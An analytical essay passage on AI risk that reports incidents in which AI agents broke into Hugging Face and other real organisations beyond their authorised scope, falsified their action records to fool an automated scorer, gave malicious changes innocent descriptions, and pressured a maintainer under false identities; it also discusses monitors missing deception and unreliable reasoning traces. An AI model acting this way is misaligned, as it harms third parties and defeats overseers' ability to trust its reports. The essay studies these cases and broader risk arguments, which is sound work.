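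A month later, investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, corrected part of this account. They had spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models write out before acting. They judge in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers.

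Their explanation begins with the tasks, an estimated 30% to 40% of which were impossible to do in the required way. The agents soon found another way to get the right answers, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave. The model listed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, and a wish to help other agents for 21. When it picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and its staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully. So the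 judgement about the main motive is reasonable, but the percentages are rough.

Judging by the reasons they wrote down, most of the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face if they had already known how to satisfy the scorer. One episode came close to testing this. An agent that had been directing hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest then. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

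The break-in was therefore probably a means. Whether the harm was a means depends on what we count as the harm, as in the looped trolley problem. If breaking into a company's servers is itself a harm, the agents intended that harm. The trouble and expense that followed for Hugging Face were side effects, because the agents would have been just as well off without them.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a scoring check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers they already had. Their mistake does not make the attack less intentional, because intent depends on what an agent believes.

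METR's report shows that the agents knew they were hacking. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, although it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. If a person had written those lines, a prosecutor would not need to prove that the person hated Hugging Face. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, the basic hacking offence requires that the person meant to gain access and knew they had no authority to do so.

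A few agents held back. One declined to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. METR found that ethical concerns seldom made much difference to what the agents did. But an agent that wanted to do damage would be unlikely to spare the machines.

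The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. Reasoning about hiding from humans was much rarer and weaker. The clearest cases were aimed at Hugging Face, where agents gave harmful files bland, dishonest descriptions.

### Two other incidents that summer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfiguration can explain how a model could reach a real organisation, but not why it attacked one. The model might have mistaken the organisation for a practice target. It would then have intended to break in without intending to break into a real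 company, much as the nervous driver hit a pedestrian without meaning to hit his uncle. Or it might have recognised that the target was real and carried on. The best evidence would be what the model wrote and did when it met signs that it had left the exercise, and whether it stops in a repeat test that makes those signs obvious.

In late July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent used false identities to pressure a real person who maintains software that others rely on. The behaviour alone is fairly good evidence that the agent meant to deceive, because a false identity is useful only if somebody believes it. It is weaker evidence that the agent meant to distress the maintainer. Pressure usually works by making a person uncomfortable, so some discomfort was probably part of the method. To find out whether the agent wanted more than that, one would have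 to see whether it left the maintainer alone once it got what it asked for, or once the maintainer could no longer provide it.

The incident also gives a reason not to generalise from the Hugging Face case, in which an agent vetoed an approach to a real person. Agents built on different models, or given different tasks, may not rule out the same actions.

### The warning from the chimpanzees

Researchers at the same institute had already warned against reading too much into stories like these. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers credited animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and never developed a strong theory of what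 they were looking for. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

In the most famous ape anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have signed separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

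METR describes agents as altruistic because some of them ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. One agent, under pressure from another to run such an experiment, wrote that its gut was against it but that fairness required it. Training may be enough to explain the agents' behaviour, even though the message reads like a person wrestling with their conscience. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate this explanation.

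The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the Hugging Face investigation than to a report of one strange conversation. About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR tried to count their reasons instead of only quoting the most striking ones. The work of Ward and of Halpern at least partly answers the complaint about theory, because their definitions specify what evidence would count for or against intent. But METR's list of motives came from an AI model's reading of what the agents had written, not from a test of that kind.

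Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and overlook deception. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for this reading, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another copy of the same model review the case, it answered that the summary might have made the change sound too worrying. An investigator who guards only against crediting machines with too much cunning could easily miss this error.

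The comparison with apes also fails in one respect. If Nim was only copying his teachers, he had not learned a language, and the project had failed. But the agents broke into Hugging Face even if they were only imitating hackers they had read about. The warning from Summerfield and colleagues is a good reason to doubt confident claims about why an AI system did something, but it doesn't make the system any less dangerous.

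### Reasoning as evidence

Almost everything METR concluded about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, so it matters how far anyone can rely on it.

In this case, the agents' written reasoning seems to have been unusually frank. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not look at it. OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, because a model penalised for writing about cheating might learn to cheat without writing about it. Much of what the agents wrote also counted against them, such as when they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. People tend to believe confessions more readily than excuses, and it seems sensible to do so here.

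An agent's stated reasoning is more convincing when the agent acts on it even to its own disadvantage. An agent that writes about helping others may only be producing something that sounds good, but if it then gives up its own chance of passing, its actions at least match what it wrote.

A model's reasoning is text that it generates, and it may not describe what produced the behaviour. In research on emergent misalignment, some models that gave harmful answers described themselves as well behaved. The agents' notes were also terse and full of private jargon. One agent considered keeping a technique off the message board to avoid a "service patch", and METR could not tell whether it was thinking about people noticing the attack or just about a software update.

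It is even harder to learn anything from what the agents did not write. The lack of reasoning about deceiving people is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching for it, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. The ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more skillful ones.

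The counterfactual test would be a check on all this because it depends on what an agent does when its situation changes, not the reasons it gives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover that question. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Neither METR nor, by OpenAI's account, its own researchers could rerun that model in the same situation, after telling it how the test was scored, to see whether it would leave Hugging Face alone.

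## Harm that people intend and harm that nobody intends

Malicious people can use machines to do harm, even if no machine is ever malicious itself. Hawking contrasted malice with competence as two things an AI might have. But someone who wants to poison a crowd may not be competent enough to do it alone, and an obedient machine could help.

Imagine a country of 60 million people where, to use invented figures, one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, and one in 10,000 knows how to make a suitable weapon. If the knowledge and the wish to kill are unrelated, 60 people have the wish, and on average 0.006 of them also have the knowledge. If AI brings the knowledge to one person in 100, that average rises to 0.6. The danger grows a hundredfold even though no more people wish to kill. The real increase would probably be smaller, because an attacker would still need materials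 and a laboratory. Experts still take the problem seriously. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement in which the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, divides the risks of AI into three groups. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises them as malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which are wider harms to society from many people and organisations using AI.

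Malicious use includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and fake images and recordings. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report as saying that many of the tools for making fakes cost little or nothing, "require no technical expertise, and can be used anonymously". The systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

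A malfunction here is behavior that a system's makers did not intend, regardless of what the system was trying to do. The category therefore includes both unreliable answers and loss of control. It groups a chatbot that gets a date wrong with a planner that locks out the people who could stop it, although only the planner would resist repair.

An older division separates accidents, misuse and structural risks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that people who think only about accidents and misuse focus too much on the last step before the harm. They asked what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Someone might have prevented misuse by changing the attacker's mind or keeping the technology away from him, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave it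 about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow off.

An accident can have more than one kind of cause. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More cautious engineers might have left emergency braking enabled, but they would have been under the same pressure.

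The engineers' decision is also hard to classify as accident or misuse, because they did not want anyone to die but switched the braking off on purpose. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligence between the two. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out that calling something an accident need not excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The law's grades of intent suit such cases better because they include recklessness and negligence as separate categories.

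### What published lists of risks contain

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and other researchers at MIT and elsewhere (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified 1,480 of them by cause.

| Question | Answer | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | An AI system | 42% |
| | People | 38% |
| | Both together, or unclear | 21% |
| Is the harm intended? | Yes | 35% |
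| | No | 35% |
| | Not specified | about 30% |

(The shares for cause add up to 101% because of rounding.) The figure for unspecified intent is the remainder after subtracting the other two. An earlier version with 1,612 risks, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), put it at 31%. The researchers had too little information to code another 136 risks in the latest version at all. If those are included, a little over a third of the risks have no clear statement about intent.

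MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". That covers foreseen side effects and harm used as a means to a goal as well as malice, so the 35% is not a measure of malice.

The totals for cause and intent are also separate, so they do not show how much of the intended harm comes from people. Another part of the coding gives a better idea. In the earlier version, 16% of the risks came under malicious actors and misuse, and 7% concerned AI systems pursuing their own goals against human goals or values. The first category appeared in 71% of the documents and the second in 48%, so people who write about AI risk do consider human malice.

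These counts show which harms writers have thought of and how often they leave the cause vague. They don't measure how likely or serious the harms are, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. If ten documents mention fraud, it counts ten times, and a document that divides fraud into six kinds can add six entries. A document that mentions human extinction once adds one entry. Slattery and colleagues also did not have two people independently extract and code every risk, which would have caught more errors.

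### What people report

Reported AI incidents involve malicious actors more often than failures of the AI systems themselves. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public and experts. It classed 51% of the incidents as intentional, and a more recent page from the initiative still gives about half. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the initiative's timeline. Malicious actors accounted for 35% of all the incidents, compared with 22% for failures and limitations of the AI systems, and for 57% of the incidents from 2025. Most of the malice was fairly ordinary, with fraud, scams or targeted manipulation making up 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors.

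A language model sorts the incidents, but this may not be the main weakness. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. On the causal questions, every model agreed with the experts' final verdict more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to be conclusive.

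The bigger problem is that people report some kinds of incidents more than others. A faked video of a politician will probably reach the news, but someone turned down for a job by a biased program may never know why. Changes in what people choose to report can also affect the totals. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from chatbot use rose, including cases of so-called ChatGPT psychosis. The database also cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet. It is good evidence that people already use AI to hurt others, mostly by cheating them, but poor evidence about whether people or machines would cause the worst harm.

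### Lanier's drones

Lanier argued in 2014 that if malicious people and badly directed machines can do the same damage, it may be pointless to ask which of them to fear. In his thought experiment, somebody works out how to print small, cheap drones that fly off and kill people. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists make so many that nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same thing.

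Lanier thought it made no difference who or what was behind the drones, because a random process would be just as bad if it launched enough of them. In his view, the harm comes from the "actuator", the part of a system that acts on the physical world, so society has to stop such devices from spreading. He thought people in technology talked about algorithms taking over the world to avoid this uncomfortable political problem.

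He is right as far as the people underneath the drones are concerned. A net over a stadium protects them equally well no matter who sent the drone, and controls on explosives hinder every attacker. Regulating the device also lets a government act before anyone has settled whether machines have motives.

But Lanier assumes that the teenagers and the program would do exactly the same thing, which is a large part of what is in dispute. Once the attacks had started, the police would also want to know whether teenagers or a program was behind them.

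| Source of the drones | Would threats deter it? | Is there anything to offer? | What if the police block the drones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | Often, since most of them fear prison | Perhaps, if they have a grievance | Many would give up |
| A terrorist group with demands | Sometimes | Concessions, which might encourage other groups | It looks for another weapon |
| A capable AI using the deaths as a means | Perhaps, but a threat also gives it a reason to disable whoever makes it | Another way to reach its goal | It looks for another weapon |
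| Faulty software | No | No | The attacks stop, and its owner will probably help to fix it |

Teenagers also have to sleep, and they recruit friends one at a time, any of whom might tell a parent, whereas a program can run as many copies of itself as it can find computers for. But if all the copies run on one company's machines, the company may be able to switch them off together. OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Whether people can correct an AI system therefore depends a lot on where it is running and whether it has a reason to stop them.

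The Hugging Face attack also shows a limit to governing devices. The agents did their damage through network connections and stolen credentials. A government can ban assassination drones because hardly anybody has a good use for them, but internet connections have too many ordinary uses to ban, so the government has to pay attention to who or what is using them.

Lanier added that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack. That was reasonable in 2014, but it is different from claiming that an algorithm capable of running one would not matter.

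### When nobody wants the harm

For all four sources in the table, investigators would have something to look for, but a structural risk may have no culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention a well-known but disputed argument that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War. On this account, the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so decisions meant as defensive helped to start the war.

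AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If it helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing its ability to strike back, and so escalate first in a crisis. The fighting that follows might not involve any AI.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to humanity's position as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their own societies without any sudden takeover by machines. In outline:

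1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. For instance, a business needs workers and a state needs taxpayers.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more of the work.
3. Organisations that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't, so most of them do it.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
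5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Businesses that need few workers, for example, can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. In the end people may have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 units of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that halves wages for a year costs it 30, so it has to take the strikers seriously. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 4, the same strike costs it 2, and the government can ignore the strikers even if it doesn't dislike them.

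The argument also does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey. It is therefore quite different from instrumental convergence, and evidence that AI systems behave well does not refute it.

Critics reply that if AI systems really do what people want, people will not end up with a world they hate. People could ask their AI advisers where things were heading, and a system that cared about human welfare would look after them even if they had no economic power.

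Obedient AI systems are not enough by themselves to prevent harm that nobody intends, whether they serve one person or humanity as a whole. Suppose a factory owner asks an AI that follows his wishes whether replacing his staff will harm society. It may truthfully tell him that it will do a little harm, but that if he alone keeps his staff, his rivals will put him out of business and the workers will be replaced anyway. He still faces the same choice. A system designed to serve humanity as a whole might refuse to help him, but then he would have a reason to buy a different one.

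Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a case where countries acted together against a technology's unintended effects. Good AI advisers could make such agreements easier to negotiate and check. Voters could also tax the owners of AI and share out the money while their votes still have influence. The argument is therefore weakest at its last step, which depends on people failing to act during the whole period when they still could. A defender can plausibly reply that each change along the way will look like an improvement, but this shows only that the outcome is possible, not that we should expect it.

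Oil states offer some evidence about the fourth step. Countries that get most of their income from natural resources tend to have worse institutions and more inequality, and a common explanation is that their governments do not depend much on their citizens' work. Norway is an exception, and it built strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Together, these cases suggest that a government's dependence on its citizens matters a good deal, but that good institutions can outlast it.

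The second step was still at an early stage in February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report found that AI agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs, and that they complemented workers more than they replaced them.

If the process did go further, it would also help malicious people. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse to obey. A state that replaced them with obedient machines would lose that protection against dictatorship, even if it did so only to save money.

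## The argument that looks a century ahead and names no date

A sceptic can accept that machines might one day do harm, whether through malice, indifference or obedience, and still answer that no such machine will exist for a very long time. Brooks gave this answer when he told people to relax for the next few hundred years. Supporters of the long-horizon argument reply that AI will surpass people at some point in the next century or so, and that this is reason enough to prepare, whatever the date.

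Hawking gave a short version of this argument at a London conference in 2015. Business Insider's *In the next 100 years 'computers will overtake humans'* (2015) reports that he predicted computers would overtake humans within 100 years and said that "when that happens" people would need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with theirs. Taken literally, this would leave alignment until too late, but on Reddit that autumn, in the answers Tegmark reprinted, he asked for research to start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

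The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk, set the argument out more fully:

1. Intelligence is a matter of processing information in a physical system, so things other than brains can have it.
2. People will keep improving their computers unless something stops them.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit.
4. So people will at some point build machines more intelligent than themselves.

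Harris challenged anyone who doubted the conclusion to say which of the three assumptions was wrong. None of them involves malice, and he told his audience that machines were unlikely to become "spontaneously malevolent". He worried that a very competent machine could destroy people if its goals differed even slightly from theirs. He did not need a date either, since he said progress only had to "keep going", with or without Moore's law.

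### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for the first premise is the human brain, which Harris called "salty porridge" in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015). The brain is 1,200 cc of matter that can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar situations, so matter can be intelligent. This does not prove that a digital computer can be, and Harris says only that there is no reason to think otherwise. The argument needs only a machine that performs as well as an intelligent person, so Searle's objection that such a computer would not really be intelligent does not refute it. To reject the premise, a critic would have to find something brains do that affects behaviour and that no machine could do.

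Harris defends the second premise by asking what could stop progress permanently. His serious examples are nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and he concludes that anything that stopped it would have to be the worst thing that ever happened. But progress could also end less dramatically. Better computers might become too expensive for the benefits they bring, or governments might agree to stop, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Harris says there is "no brake to pull", but he does not defend this political claim. His conclusion should therefore be that machines will surpass people unless progress fails or people halt it.

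The third premise is probably the safest. Hawking pointed out that people evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Harris imagines a scale of intelligence running from a chicken to the mathematician John von Neumann, and sees no reason for it to stop there. He adds that speed alone would be enough. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the brain's chemistry, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

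That calculation assumes that the machine needs no more steps per thought than a brain does. If it needed a million times as many, it would think at human speed. Even a very fast biologist would also have to wait for the bacteria to grow. Neither point shows that von Neumann was as intelligent as anything can be.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is less secure than it looks. Harris says that any progress is enough, but progress can continue forever without getting very far. A climber who gains 100 metres on the first day, and half the previous day's gain on each day after that, climbs every day but never gets above 200 metres, so he will not reach a summit at 250.

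Lanier had made a related objection in 2014 to people who thought science would soon understand everything about the brain because knowledge of it was growing exponentially. He called it absurd to infer from acceleration that one will arrive soon "if you don't know the basic geography which you're traversing". Even if the acceleration is impressive, the obstacles may be too.

This is a strong objection to Kurzweil, who used exponential growth to pick a year. It does not refute Harris, who never said "soon", but it is a problem for Hawking's hundred years, because setting a limit of a century assumes some idea of how far away AGI is. Supporters of the argument who keep the century have to defend at least a fair chance that AGI will arrive in that time. Without it, their claim is hard to dispute but gives nobody a reason to do anything this decade.

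### Why its supporters want to start early

MIRI gives two reasons. One is that making AGI safe may take longer than making it work, so even 200 years would be too short if safe AGI took 250. The other is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a system that is too safe would be better than one that is not safe enough.

MIRI supports the claim that safety lags behind by citing the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who explains why security usually has to catch up with new technology. Researchers are not interested in securing a capability until somebody has shown that the capability is possible. Security also costs money without adding anything that customers can see, so companies put off paying for it.

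Fisher's explanation only partly supports an early start. If the problem is money, a government or charity can pay for research that companies neglect. But if researchers cannot tell what needs securing until the technology exists, paying them earlier will not help much.

Harris argues that we have "no idea how long it will take us" to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. He borrows a comparison from Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation warns people to get ready for its arrival on Earth in 50 years. Nobody would just count down the months. The comparison makes 50 years feel short, but the aliens are certain to come and have given a date. A closer parallel would be a message that they might come, in ten years or in two hundred.

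People who expected AGI much sooner reasoned the same way. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and that people who held one wanted to start preparing because it could take a long time.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year in which it has not arrived already, and has a 50% chance of arriving within 60 years. The yearly chance is then a little over 1%. Suppose also that learning to make AGI safe takes 30 years of research, and that unfinished research is useless. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is:

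1 − 2^(−t/60)

If research starts now, it finishes in year 30, and the chance that AGI arrives before then is 29%. If research starts in 30 years, it finishes in year 60, and the chance rises to 50%. Waiting adds 21 percentage points because AGI has twice as long to arrive before the research is finished.

If AGI has not arrived after 30 years, the people who waited face the same choice again. Starting then leaves a 29% chance of being unready, and waiting another 30 years raises it to 50%. With a constant yearly chance, they never get a signal that it is time to start.

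The figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance of being unready if research starts now | If it starts in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29% | 50% |
| The median arrival is 300 years away | 7% | 13% |
| The research takes only 5 years | 6% | 33% |
| AGI certainly cannot arrive in the first 60 years | 0% | 0% |
| Research in the first 30 years is worth a tenth as much as later research | 48% | 50% |

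There is reason to start the research now even if the median estimate for AGI is distant. With a median of 300 years, waiting still nearly doubles the risk, though from a low level. Waiting adds risk even if the research would be quick, because AGI might arrive during the 30 years when nobody is working on it. Waiting is safe only if people can be sure that AGI will not arrive before the delayed research is finished, and somebody who admits to guessing the date cannot be sure.

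The last row weakens the case for starting early much more. Thirty years of early research count as only three, so the work needs another 27 and finishes in year 57. The head start reduces the risk by less than two percentage points. The case therefore depends less on when AGI arrives than on whether anyone can do useful work so far in advance.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The most popular objection to early work on AI safety is a joke, which Harris quotes from an unnamed researcher, that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who made it in a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion. The interview survives on Splinter under the title *The case against killer robots*.

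The interviewer had asked whether Ng expected sentient AI in 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then be a pressing problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to others starting committees on killer robots but didn't want to be on one.

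Harris calls any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur". That would be a sufficient reply if Ng had said only that the danger was far away, but Harris does not answer Ng's argument that the distance is a reason to think nobody can yet work on the problem productively.

The comparison is weak because overpopulation is slow and easy to measure. A colony that counted its inhabitants would see the problem coming decades ahead, and could build more housing or accept fewer settlers. If it miscalculated, people would be cramped for a while. By contrast, Harris thinks that with self-improving AI "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right".

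Contaminating Mars is a better comparison for his purpose. If a spacecraft carried living bacteria there and they spread, nobody could remove them, so engineers have to clean the spacecraft before it leaves Earth rather than wait until there is a colony to protect.

Whether AI is more like the housing or the bacteria depends on whether people could correct a dangerous system after building it. They would have time to learn from their mistakes with a faulty program that does nothing to prevent repair, but not with a planner that disables anyone who might change its goal. So the long-horizon argument gets much of its urgency from instrumental convergence, even though that idea does not appear in it.

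### Whether early work would fit

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), takes Ng's practical worry seriously, even though he wants people to reduce the risks from AI. He says that the further away something is, the harder it is to foresee. Someone who spends ten years on methods for making self-improving AI safe may then learn that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Better tools might also have made the same work easier later. For such reasons, Ord thinks that specific research done now could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. That is the assumption in the last row of the table.

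The economist Robin Hanson drew a stronger conclusion in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019. He thought people should wait to address most problems until the trouble appears "in a substantial form", because by then they will know more and the resources they have saved will have grown. He allowed for exceptions but was not persuaded that AI was one, and he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

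Hanson would therefore reject the illustration's constant yearly chance, under which AGI arrives without warning. A 30-year research programme that starts only when clear signs appear will finish in time if they come 30 years before AGI, but 20 years late if they come only ten years before. The disagreement is partly about how much warning there will be, and partly about how far extra people and money could shorten the work once it began.

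Ord is unsure about that last point. Some research may have to proceed in stages however many people are available, just as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. But the business examples he knew suggested that this justified starting at most a couple of years early. The 30 years in the illustration could be far too long if a large enough team could do the same work in five.

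MIRI responds to the charge that early work is useless by arguing that such work has already succeeded in other fields. One of its examples is post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes that quantum computers could not break. Cryptographers began this work long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the codes in use.

Cryptographers' preparation for quantum computers is a good example of early work, but an unusually favourable one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could break widely used codes. Cryptographers therefore knew exactly which attack to prepare for, although nobody could yet build the machine. Safety researchers have no comparably exact description of AGI.

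The record of AI safety itself is mixed. Bostrom and Russell wrote mostly about planners that pursue a fixed objective, while today's most capable systems are language models that can take on personas from human writing. Nobody could have run the experiments on emergent misalignment in 2015, because the models did not exist. But some of the general ideas proved useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, they were seeking information as a means to another goal, and information is on the usual list of things a planner would want.

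Ord would leave most specific research until later and begin with work that remains useful even if the details turn out to be wrong, such as training people, raising money and checking that the effort is heading in the right direction. He suggests that an hour spent recruiting people to the field early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or persuades other academics to take it seriously.

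In the illustration, suppose people spend the first 30 years only on training, and this halves the time the research then takes. They finish in year 45, with a 41% chance of being unready, compared with 48% if they had spent those 30 years on research worth a tenth as much as the same work done later. The figures are invented, but they show how a head start could help even if Ng and Hanson are right about specific research. Ord kept to this mixed approach in a 2026 interview with Wiblin, where he said he wanted governments to guard against early AI while also building institutions, treaties and technical methods that might take many years.

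### What people could have foreseen in 1780

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can see far enough ahead to make such plans in detail. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's and decline to say what comes after it. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society and made some preparations, but "it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers".

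They see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from moderately capable AI to something far beyond people. They don't claim that AI will stop improving, but if change is gradual, people will be able to prepare for each stage as it gets closer. A reader could accept everything they say about electricity, still think a sudden leap is possible, and want to prepare for it.

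The Industrial Revolution can also support the case for a limited kind of early preparation. Somebody in 1780 could not have written safety rules for a power station, but might have guessed that machines would take over more and more of the work of human and animal muscles. A table of safe boiler pressures would not have helped with electric motors, but a body of inspectors with the right to enter any factory could have visited electric factories as well as steam-powered ones. The long-horizon argument needs only the general prediction that machines will surpass people, not a description of the machines.

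Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that even general plans may go wrong. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of the world up to 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He was looking only five years ahead, so his errors are a problem for anyone who hopes to design institutions decades in advance. Their remedy is resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms. Societies can start building that early too, without guessing what the harms will be.

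### Testing the comparison with flight

MIRI also defends early work by comparing AGI with flight. Brooks could not know that AGI was centuries away, just as nobody in 1850 could have known that about flight. MIRI adds that we may instead be in the position of someone in 1750, and it warns against judging such people with hindsight.

The Wright brothers flew in 1903. If making aeroplanes safe had taken 30 years of research, the work would have had to start by 1873 to finish in time. A programme that began in 1750 would have finished 123 years early, one that began in 1850 would have finished 23 years early, and one that began in 1880 would have finished seven years late. People at the time had no way to tell which of these situations they were in.

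One objection to MIRI's comparison is that it uses flight, a technology that people did eventually invent. People also tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and nobody in 1750 needed to prepare for those. But birds showed that flight was possible, as brains do for intelligence, while nothing in nature runs forever without a source of energy. The objection therefore fails, although nobody could have worked out from birds when people would invent flying machines.

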